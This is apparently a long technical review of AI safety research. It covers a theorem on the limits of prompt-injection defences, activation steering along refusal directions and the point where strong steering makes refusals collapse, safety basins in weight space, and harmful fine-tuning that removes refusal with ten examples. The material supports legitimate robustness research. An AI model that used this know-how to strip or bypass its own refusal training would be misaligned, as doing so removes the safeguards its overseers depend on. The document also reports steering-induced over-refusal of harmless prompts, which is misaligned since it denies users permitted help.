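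The project's main answer to this objection is Tietze's extension theorem, which guarantees that scores at finitely many points of a suitable space extend to a continuous function on the whole space. *From Discrete to Continuous* gives the example of four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, with a threshold of 0.5. Any continuous function through these scores has both safe and unsafe points, so boundary fixation applies to it. *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)* concludes that the impossibility is "a property of the data" and doesn't depend on how anyone interpolates between the scores.

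Every such function has a boundary point, but its position varies from function to function. If the prompt that scores 0.30 is at position 0 and the one that scores 0.76 is at position 1, a straight line between them reaches 0.5 at position 0.43, while another continuous curve could reach it at 0.99. Tietze's theorem shows only that such a function exists, and the data don't determine which curve describes the model, if either does.

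A defence can meet the theorem's conditions and still make every real prompt safe. Suppose each prompt is a point in n-dimensional space, f is continuous, and no real prompt scores exactly τ. There are finitely many real prompts up to a maximum length. Let D leave the safe region and its limit points unchanged, and send every unsafe real prompt to one chosen safe prompt. The unsafe prompts all lie some distance from the safe region, so D is continuous where it is defined so far. Applying Tietze's theorem to each coordinate extends D continuously to the whole space, and the extended D still preserves utility. It leaves a boundary point unchanged, as the theorem on defences requires, but that point corresponds to no real prompt. D may need to be extremely steep, so the construction doesn't contradict the results that limit K.

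In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make a related point without using continuity. They argue that training on a finite set of wordings can't by itself guarantee that a model treats every equivalent wording alike.

### The discrete version

Bhatt and colleagues also give a version for finite sets of prompts that does not assume continuity. If a defence D preserves utility and is complete, it must map two different prompts to the same prompt. To see why, take an unsafe prompt u and let v = D(u). Completeness makes v safe, so D(v) = v by utility preservation. So D maps both u and v to v, and u and v are different because u is unsafe and v is safe.

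This is a much weaker obstacle, because it allows complete defences. In the gas example, such a defence would turn the request for instructions into the question about which products to keep apart, so both users would get the safety advice. Some defences merge prompts deliberately. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents, includes a guard that replaces every flagged text with one fixed placeholder.

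*Discrete Impossibility* describes the drawback as lost information. The model can't distinguish an original prompt from a rewritten one, so any auditing has to happen before the rewrite. This usually seems minor, since a system can store the original prompt first.

The project's code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, also claims that some non-safe inputs must go unremedied in "discrete token spaces", provided something prevents the unchanged prompts from being exactly the safe ones. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because if D leaves every safe prompt unchanged and the unchanged prompts are not exactly the safe ones, D must also leave some non-safe prompt unchanged. A defence that replaces exactly the non-safe prompts doesn't meet the condition.

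In practice, the larger loss comes from guards that can't identify exactly which prompts are unsafe. An agent summarising an email may need to report that the sender asked for a document by Friday, and a guard may remove that sentence because it looks like an instruction. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built *SecFid*, a benchmark of 1,168 cases, to study this problem and evaluated 48 configurations. They distinguish models that ignore an injected instruction but still process it as data from models that silently drop it. Benchmarks that check only whether the model followed the instruction count both as secure. The accompanying paper, *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, reports that the strongest defences often achieve security by aggressively suppressing text that looks like an instruction. The theorem's definition of utility preservation excludes this loss, which comes from treating harmless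 text as harmful.

### The experiments

The experiments use a method from a companion paper by the same seven researchers, *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Judge models score replies from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and f is the highest category score. Another model rates each prompt on how indirect it is and how much authority it claims. These two ratings place the prompt on a 25-by-25 grid, and a search keeps the highest-scoring prompt it finds in each cell.

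Two prompts with the same two ratings can have different scores, so f is not a function of those ratings. The grid records the worst score found so far in each cell, and a longer search could change that score. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that prompts are discrete and define continuity only with respect to ratings or embeddings.

For the main test of the theorem, Bhatt and colleagues ran 400 evaluations on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The evaluations filled 82 of the grid's 625 cells, and 66 of those 82 scored above 0.5. The steepest slope was 23.6 per unit of distance. Neighbouring cells are about 0.04 apart, so at its steepest the score changed by nearly its full range from one cell to the next. Among the boundary cells, the score closest to the threshold was still 0.375 away. The researchers attribute this gap to the coarse grid and expect it to vanish on a finer one, but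 it would vanish only if the score is continuous, and a real jump would produce the same gap on this grid.

Their first check used the identity defence, which leaves every prompt unchanged. Here ℓ is 0, so the theorem predicts that the cells with f(x) > τ stay unsafe. Those cells were unsafe to begin with, so the prediction matched all 66 cells by construction.

A second check used a defence that moves prompts. The researchers fitted a smooth surface to the 82 scores and moved each cell at 89.5° to the direction of steepest descent, so less than 1% of each move went downhill. This kept ℓ at 0.86 and K at 1.05, which made ℓ(K + 1) about 1.8, far below the steepest slope of 23.6. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would remain unsafe, and all 3 did, along with 65 others.

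The prediction was correct, but a defence that moves cells almost along the contours will leave most of them unsafe whether or not the theorem applies. The defence also moved all 82 cells, apparently including safe ones, which a utility-preserving defence must leave unchanged.

The researchers then tried discontinuous defences, which move cells by a limited number of grid steps:

| Largest move, in grid steps | Cells still unsafe |
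| --- | --- |
| 0 (identity) | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 |

With a reach of 8 steps, no tested cell remained unsafe. This illustrates how jumping allows a defence to be complete, and it is consistent with the theorem, which gives no positive prediction for these defences. But these defences work only on the grid, where moving a cell means using the score stored at its destination. The experiment doesn't show that a real system could rewrite the prompts this way and keep their meaning.

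Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B: a filter based on perplexity (how unexpected the text is to a language model), a paraphrasing model and a rewriter guided by written principles. Of the cells that had been unsafe, 76.5% stayed unsafe with the filter, 70.0% with paraphrasing and 27.3% with the rewriter. With the rewriter, the search filled only 18.7% of the grid, down from 63.0%, and the number of unsafe cells fell from 370 to about 107. The paper also reports that the unsafe share of filled cells fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but this understates the improvement because it leaves out the cells that the search no longer filled.

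Munshi and colleagues report no violations of the inequality that limits how far a defence can lower scores. They estimate L at 6.75 and K at between 13 and 23. At a distance of one grid step, even the smallest estimate of K gives a lower limit of about −3 for a score that can't fall below 0, so no result at that distance could have violated the inequality. They also class all three defences as continuous, although a filter that accepts or rejects text is discontinuous.

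GPT-5-mini is the case where the theorem doesn't apply. In the companion study, 15,000 queries filled 72% of the grid and produced no score above 0.50, so with τ = 0.5 the search found no unsafe region. Unsafe prompts may still exist among those the search didn't try. In a smaller run with τ = 0.3, 7 of the 14 filled cells were unsafe. Whether the theorem applies to this model therefore depends on the threshold, and raising the threshold only changes which replies count as unsafe.

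### Scope and criticism

*Limitations & Counter-examples*, also on the project's website, lists safety measures that the theorem doesn't cover, including safety training, architecture changes, blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, output filters, human review and systems that can reject a prompt outright. The refusals compared along the paths between models A and B come from training, so the theorem sets no limit on them.

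Some readers have taken the result further than this. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a post on a software practitioner's blog, presents it as one of two formal proofs that prompt injection "cannot be fully solved". HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* (2026) objects that the theorem is narrower and doesn't show that every layer of security must fail. HOL has an interest in this narrower reading because it sells a security product that works outside the theorem's scope, but the paper's list of exceptions supports the reading.

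The other proof the blog post cites comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian. They argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack that relies on false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an agent might receive a message saying its user has approved a payment. If the agent can't check the claim, it has to treat true and false versions alike, so it will sometimes be wrong whether it pays or refuses. This trade-off doesn't depend on continuity, so it also applies to discrete text and discontinuous defences.

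## Raising the strength of a refusal direction

The theorem on rewriting defences doesn't apply to steering, which leaves the prompt alone and adds a vector r to the activations at a chosen layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + αr

If r makes refusal more likely, model A, which answers the household question, should start refusing as α rises. In several experiments, the refusals then disappear as α rises further.

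### Computing the direction

The usual method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracted the averages:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and keeps the systematic difference between the two sets. With α = 1, steering moves a harmless prompt's activation by the difference between the sets' average activations. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the vector can make a model refuse harmless requests.

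Computing a refusal direction takes few prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, directions computed from random samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from a much larger pool. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including the model's recognition of harm. The researchers also computed a direction by comparing harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it had answered. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the usual one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

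Strengths can't be compared across models. After rescaling each direction to length 1, the same researchers needed a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B to get high refusal rates from most directions.

### How many directions refusal needs

Models also refuse because they lack information or can't do what the user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions were distinct but clearly related. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, while two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to 0. Adding almost any of them at high strength made the models refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording. For example, one direction produced remarks about not being human, and another produced short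 expressions of confusion.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They built 213 sets of four similarly worded prompts, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on activations to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

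Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, set a stricter test, in which a set of directions must both induce and suppress refusal while the text stays coherent. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but five were not enough for refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. In Llama, the failure was in suppressing those refusals. This is consistent with the finding that nearly any refusal direction can induce refusal, because inducing a behaviour is easier than accounting for every way the model produces it.

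*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in reasoning models depends partly on the written reasoning, so a direction in the activations does not fully explain it.

### Refusals of safe requests rise too

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured Gemma-2-9B's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates when the model is steered with a direction computed from safety refusals and with one computed from requests that treat the model as human. The paper's figures for unsteered models are inconsistent, so the comparison starts at a steering strength of 10.

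| Direction and prompts | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, harmful | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety, harmless | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Treated as human, harmful | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Treated as human, harmless | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |

Almost all of the increase in refusals comes from harmless prompts, because the model already refuses 95% of the harmful ones at the lowest strength. The refusal rate for harmless prompts passes 50% between strengths of 10 and 30 with the safety direction, and between 30 and 60 with the other direction. Both curves level off near 100%, and neither decreases anywhere in the tested range.

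### The inverted U

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the strength far enough that refusal collapsed. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can add a feature to the activations just as they can add a difference of averages. He, Wang and colleagues picked a feature associated with refusal at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B and another at layer 19 of Qwen3-4B.

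As the strength increased, the refusal rate for unsafe requests rose, peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell nearly to zero. The next table gives refusal rates without steering and at the strengths chosen from that range. XSTest includes safe requests that sound dangerous, like the household question. WildGuard and the mixed set cover a wider range of prompts.

| Model and test set | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered |
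| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 76.0% |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| 1.7B, mixed | 0.9% | 10.6% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| 4B, XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| 4B, WildGuard | 4.4% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| 4B, mixed | 0.8% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

On all three test sets, the 4B model's refusal rate rose by more percentage points for safe requests than for unsafe ones. He et al. describe the larger model's peaks as 90% to 95%, which matches the results on XSTest and the mixed set but not on WildGuard.

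Adding a randomly chosen feature also cut the 4B model's refusals of unsafe requests on the mixed set, from 76.0% to 1.2%. A large enough push in an unrelated direction can therefore remove refusals, so the collapse past the peak can be explained without a mechanism specific to refusal.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same pattern for other behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits and imitations of famous people, at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

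Across all of Bas and Novak's steering trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. They also checked whether the separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector predicted how well it worked. The correlation was −0.045, so researchers can't use the separation to choose the best strength.

### Why refusal rises and then falls

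Normalisation is probably part of the explanation. Later layers rescale each activation before using it, so the effect of αr depends on its size relative to h. Suppose r has length 1 and is perpendicular to an activation of length 1. At α = 4, their sum h + αr has length √17, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the original activation's contribution to about 0.24. As α grows, the rescaled vector approaches r, whatever the prompt was. A model that receives nearly the same input at every position has little information to use in writing a sentence, which may be why strong steering often produces repetition.

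Theoretical work by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, cited in Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), supports this account. In their simplified model, the prediction loss on the training text has no linear term in α, so for small α it changes roughly in proportion to α². If the push towards refusal grows roughly in proportion to α, it can outweigh the damage at moderate strengths but fall short of it at high ones.

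In an invented example with this shape, the reply to the household question is an answer, a refusal or broken text, with logits of 0, 12α − 4 and 12α² − 8 respectively.

| α | Answer | Refusal | Broken text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The refusal probability rises past 0.5 at α ≈ 0.33 and falls back below it at α ≈ 1.26. Someone who tested only α = 0 and α = 2 would see almost no refusals at either end and might conclude that the vector has no effect on refusal. Because both ends are below 0.5, the intermediate value theorem doesn't guarantee a crossing, and only tests in between can reveal the two that occur. The flat–jump–flat curves between two prompts don't have this problem, since their ends differ.

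### Threshold strength

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, reduce each curve to one number, the smallest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

Here B is the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts. The experiment covered hundreds of sparse-autoencoder features at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

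| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Median α* among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | 5 |

α* is only as precise as the grid of tested strengths. An α* of 5 means that the feature missed the threshold at a strength of 3 and reached it at 5, so the crossing could be anywhere between the two. α* also describes only the first crossing. A feature that raises refusal by 10 points at a strength of 3 but makes the text incoherent at 5 gets the same α* as one that also crosses at 3 and keeps raising refusal up to a strength of 20.

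Khan and colleagues could partly predict a feature's threshold from the density of its neighbours. If two features have a cosine of c, adding α of one also moves the activation by about αc along the other. Adding a feature with many close neighbours therefore moves the activation along all of them, and if they promote refusal too, a smaller strength is enough. In the 9B model at layer 20, the rank correlation between neighbour density and threshold was −0.55. It was weaker in the 2B model at the same layer (−0.29) and absent among the responsive features of Qwen3-8B.

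All 300 features tested in Llama raised refusal by 10 points at some strength. The study did not add random vectors as a control, so it is hard to know how much of this increase is specific to the features.

### The half-effect dose

Pharmacologists describe a drug by the dose that produces half of its maximum effect, the EC50. Pinto applies this to steering by fitting an S-shaped curve with four parameters. A common form is

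R(α) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)^s)

where r₀ is the response without steering, r₁ the plateau, s the steepness and m the half-effect dose. At α = m, the response is halfway from r₀ to r₁. That need not be 0.5: if refusal rises from 10% to a plateau of 70%, m is where it reaches 40%.

Pinto used greedy decoding, so a gradual curve can consist of many abrupt flips, each on a different prompt and at its own strength. If every prompt flips at most once, half of the flips have happened by strength m.

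Pinto measured the response to the same vector in ordinary chat and in an agent, where the model works through a task in steps and calls tools. One part of the experiment bypasses refusal. The other, labelled "induce", evidently strengthens it and gave these half-effect doses:

| Model | Chat | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
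| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

In Gemma-3-12B, the agent needed 62% of the chat dose. In Llama, the agent needed 21% more than the chat dose, but that difference is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule about which doses to include. A developer who tunes the strength in chat may therefore get too much or too little refusal in an agent.

Earlier work summarised such differences with one ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. The ratio would be the same at every strength if both effects were proportional to strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so a ratio measured at one strength mostly depends on which strength the researcher picked. For Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. The ratio was large at low strength because the agent had begun to respond and the chat model hardly had,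 but the two effects were similar near their plateaus.

The half-effect dose is unreliable when the response falls at high doses, because it assumes that the response keeps rising towards a plateau. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. The fitted curve put the half-effect dose at 37.1, where the response was already falling. By that measure, the agent needed a dose 20.4 higher than the chat model did, but its response first reached 0.5 at a dose 3.6 lower than the chat model's. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

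### An effect that saturates almost at once

Some ways of raising the strength produce no gradual change to measure. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the attention keys of an instruction's tokens by a factor α, which changes how strongly later tokens attend to them. The shift in the model's internal representations reached its maximum almost as soon as α rose above 1. The shift grew smoothly when they instead increased the number of layers they scaled.

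They measured internal shifts rather than refusal, but the contrast between the two controls applies to any steering curve. A step in the curve may come from the choice of quantity on the horizontal axis, and strengthening the same intervention in another way may make the change more gradual.

### Refusal or broken text

The refusal rate can be near zero at high strength even if the model isn't answering harmful requests. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 12 phrases, such as "I cannot". A string of repeated syllables contains none of these phrases, so it counts as a non-refusal, just like a full answer. An endless loop of "I cannot" would count as a refusal. They attribute the collapse to disruption of the model's reasoning, which is plausible given the effect of the random feature, but they don't report a separate measure of coherence.

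Khan and colleagues checked a similar phrase search against an independent judge on 160 replies. Nearly every reply the search flagged was a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. It missed replies that declined in other words, for instance by objecting that a request perpetuated a stereotype. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20.

They also removed broken replies before calculating refusal rates. Their filter rejects a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or has very low probability under the unsteered model. At layer 20, it removed about 24% of replies.

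Such a filter can make steering appear to increase refusals when it doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 requests, and steering turns 30 of its 70 answers into gibberish without adding any refusals. The filter removes the gibberish, leaving 70 replies, of which 30, or 43%, are refusals. The measured refusal rate has risen by 13 points, enough to pass the 10-point threshold.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping broken replies in the denominator. When they try to induce refusal, they count a reply as a success only if it refuses and is coherent. In the example, the score would stay at 30%. The score doesn't distinguish answers from gibberish among the other 70 replies, so a curve for each of the three outcomes would be more informative than any single rate.

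Outputs can also become incoherent before the refusal score falls. In the OLMo-2-7B case, only 23% of the agent's outputs were coherent at a dose of 30, where the response peaked, and only 1% were coherent at a dose of 43. So even the peak response was poor evidence that the model understood a request and declined it.

Kang and Kim try to prevent broken text during generation. At each step, they accept the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gives it at least a fraction β of the probability it gives its own top token. Otherwise, they weaken the steering and try again. On a sample of tasks with formatting instructions, β = 0.5 raised accuracy from 72.6% to 78.2%.

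For refusal, the same check could block the intended change, because the unsteered model can give the first token of a coherent refusal as low a probability as the first token of gibberish. Suppose the unsteered model starts its reply to the household question with "Here" with probability 0.6 and with "I" with probability 0.1. At β = 0.5, a token needs a probability of at least 0.3, so the check rejects "I".

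## Perturbing and blending the weights of safety-trained models

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured how far the weights of a safety-trained model can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. The model kept refusing after small random changes, but stopped abruptly when the changes grew larger. They named the region of safe weights the safety basin. Later studies found similar basins, but also found that harmful fine-tuning can break refusal with a change thousands of times smaller than the random changes a model can withstand.

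### The original experiment

Peng and colleagues move the weights θ along a direction d and plot the ASR at each point:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here d is again either the difference between two models' weights or a random direction. For a random direction, they draw the entries from a Gaussian distribution and rescale them in each layer i:

d_i → (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

Without this step, the same noise might be negligible in a layer with large weights and destructive in one with small weights.

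They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, taking 20 steps along each axis. At each point, the perturbed model answered the first 80 AdvBench requests with greedy decoding, and they graded its replies by searching for refusal phrases.

### Random directions

All four models kept refusing when their weights changed slightly, then stopped refusing within a short further distance. The basins, or regions of weights where the models kept refusing, differed in width and depth. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

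As with strong steering, gibberish counts as a failure to refuse, so Peng and colleagues checked Llama-2's text along one random direction. Its perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until |α| passed about 0.4. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years, but it also began to answer a request for a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At α = ±0.5, it wrote nonsense. So on at least one side, there is a range of α where the model is still fluent but no longer refuses some harmful requests.

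The results differed on the other side of the same line, where the model at α = 0.25 still refused the virus request but wrongly said that the spending question lacked the necessary information. Low perplexity shows only that the text is predictable, so a fluent model may already have lost some of its abilities.

Peng and colleagues (2024) concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety, because Llama-2's scores on three subjects from the MMLU exam changed gradually along a random direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge too when they graded generated answers as right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they scored likelihoods. They argue that Peng and colleagues compared a right-or-wrong score for safety with a likelihood score for ability, which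 would explain the contrast even if refusal is not special.

Chen and colleagues also found that the basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, so few perturbations would leave the model capable but unsafe. The safety basin was much narrower in the Mistral model they tested.

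Perturbing the weights has a different effect on requests designed to get past refusal training. Peng and colleagues tested six prompts known to break Llama-2, four of which worked on the unperturbed model. Slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted these prompts better. That may be because the attackers had tuned some of the prompts to the exact weights, so almost any change to the weights stopped them working. Six prompts are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

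### From the base model to the chat model

Peng and colleagues also blended the weights of Llama-2's base and chat models. The attack success rate (ASR) was much lower at the chat end, and with the chat model's prompt format it was flat over a region around the chat model. This surprised them because fine-tuning breaks refusal so easily that they had thought unsafe models might lie right next to the chat model.

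Part of the apparent safety near the base end of the curve is a grading error. With the chat format, the base model's ASR was below 100%, although nobody had trained it to refuse. It was repeating the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the input), and the phrase search counted the repetition as a refusal.

Interpolating in a straight line between two models' weights changes every layer at once. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead copies selected blocks of weights from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart. In two pairs of models, the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the refusal behaviour that could be transferred. Adding more aligned blocks sometimes made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts, so refusal can fall on the way from an unaligned model to an aligned one. Even if refusal rises smoothly along the straight line, it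 could still fall along a path that changes one block at a time.

### From the chat model to a harmfully fine-tuned copy

Peng and colleagues created unsafe endpoints by fine-tuning Llama-2 and Vicuna for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table gives the ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
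| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

They saved a checkpoint after each epoch and projected the checkpoints onto the line from the chat model to the final model. The projected points move steadily away from the chat model and out of the basin. They chose this line because training moves the weights along very few directions, and a random line would miss nearly all of that movement.

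The picture is less informative than it looks because the line runs from a safe model to an unsafe one, so the points must leave the safe region somewhere. Projection also discards any movement perpendicular to the line, so the ASR plotted at a projected point may differ from the checkpoint's own.

The comparison with mixed training data is stronger evidence. When 100 safe examples were added to the 100 harmful ones, Llama-2's ASR stayed at 0.2% and Vicuna's at about 1%, even after ten epochs of training. On a plane through the Llama-2 chat model and its two fine-tuned versions, the model trained on the mixture lies inside the basin, while the one trained only on harmful examples lies outside it. Whether a fine-tuned model stays safe therefore depends on the direction in which the data move its weights, and not just on how short the training is.

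### What VISAGE measures

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with one number, VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], over points with S(α) < S_max

Here S is the ASR, S_max is 100, and α is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. They average the result over three random directions, after finding that this average was close to the average over eight.

Read literally, the condition S < S_max excludes from the average every point where all the attacks succeed. Suppose one model has an ASR of 0 out to |α| = 0.1 and another out to |α| = 0.4, and both jump to 100 beyond that. Both score 100, despite the fourfold difference in width. If the average included the excluded points, the scores would be 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width as a possible separate measure, which fits the literal reading. Later papers often take a higher score to indicate a larger basin,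 but that doesn't follow unless they include those points.

The scores also depend on the system prompt:

| Model | Default prompt | No system prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
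| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the older Mistral model's score by 53 points without changing its weights, so a basin is a property of the whole configuration. Llama-2's prompt lowered the scores of Mistral-v0.2 and Vicuna-v1.3 compared with their own default prompts, although Peng and colleagues describe it as improving safety in every model.

The paper proposes VISAGE as a way to estimate the risk of fine-tuning in advance. The evidence comes from only two models. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna-v1.5 and had a lower attack success rate (ASR) after the same harmful training, but after training on ten examples, their ASRs differed by only 4 points and both were above 85%. Vicuna-v1.5's VISAGE score is also 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another, a difference as large as some of the gaps between models.

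### How continuous weights can produce a step

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the refusal's opening token has the highest logit. Let the margin, M, be the difference between that logit and the next highest, and suppose noise reduces it by 40α. Under greedy decoding, the model stops refusing when 40α reaches M. If the margins of the 80 requests are spread evenly between 7 and 9, the replies change from refusal to compliance between α = 0.175 and α = 0.225. Measured at intervals of 0.05, the ASR is 0% at α = 0.15, 50% at 0.20 and 100% at 0.25. If the margins were spread from 2 to 14 instead, the ASR would rise from 0% to 100% between α = 0.05 and α = 0.35.

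Averaging over requests therefore can't create the step, because it spreads the change out unless the requests flip at similar points. AdvBench requests are mostly blatant, so their margins may well be similar. A test set with borderline requests, such as the household question, would probably produce a gentler curve.

The grid's steps of 0.05 may also be coarse enough to hide a gradual rise. When Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-7B in small steps, its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 as the noise on each weight reached 0.004. It then fell to 0.54, 0.45, 0.11 and finally 0 at 0.006. If they had measured only at 0.004 and 0.006, the decline would have looked sudden.

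Greedy decoding, which Peng and colleagues chose to make the results repeatable, also sharpens the curve. In the example, it makes the model stop refusing each request at a single value of α. If the model instead sampled between refusing and one alternative at temperature 1, each request's refusal probability would fall from 99% to 1% over a range of 0.23 in α, nearly five grid steps.

The particular list of phrases used in the search probably didn't produce the basin. Peng and colleagues found a similar shape with LlamaGuard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and with requests from another benchmark covering 11 prohibited uses. But LlamaGuard 2's output is also binary, so this check doesn't show what shape a graded score would produce.

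Chen and colleagues argue that the flat part of a basin is more than a threshold effect. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine copies with noise added to their weights for help hacking a government database, and compared the greedy replies. The wording changed, so the noise was large enough to change the most likely token at some positions. Every reply was still a refusal, though one copy offered cybersecurity advice instead.

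However, the replies they print all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differ only later. A large margin on those words would also produce this pattern, since the opening words of a refusal largely determine the rest. Plotting that margin for each request along the path would test this explanation directly.

### Testing repaired models with the basin

In later work, researchers used the basin to compare methods of protecting refusal during fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a model after harmless fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. The idea is to make harmful text less probable while disturbing the new task as little as possible. Their update is

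Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the direction that most increases the loss on harmful examples, and H describes how sharply the loss on the new task curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where the new task is sensitive and allows more where it isn't. They approximate H⁻¹ and apply the update only to the small matrices that LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, adds to the model.

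They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B after training the model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with replies. Vaccine and SaLoRA are earlier methods of protecting a model's safety.

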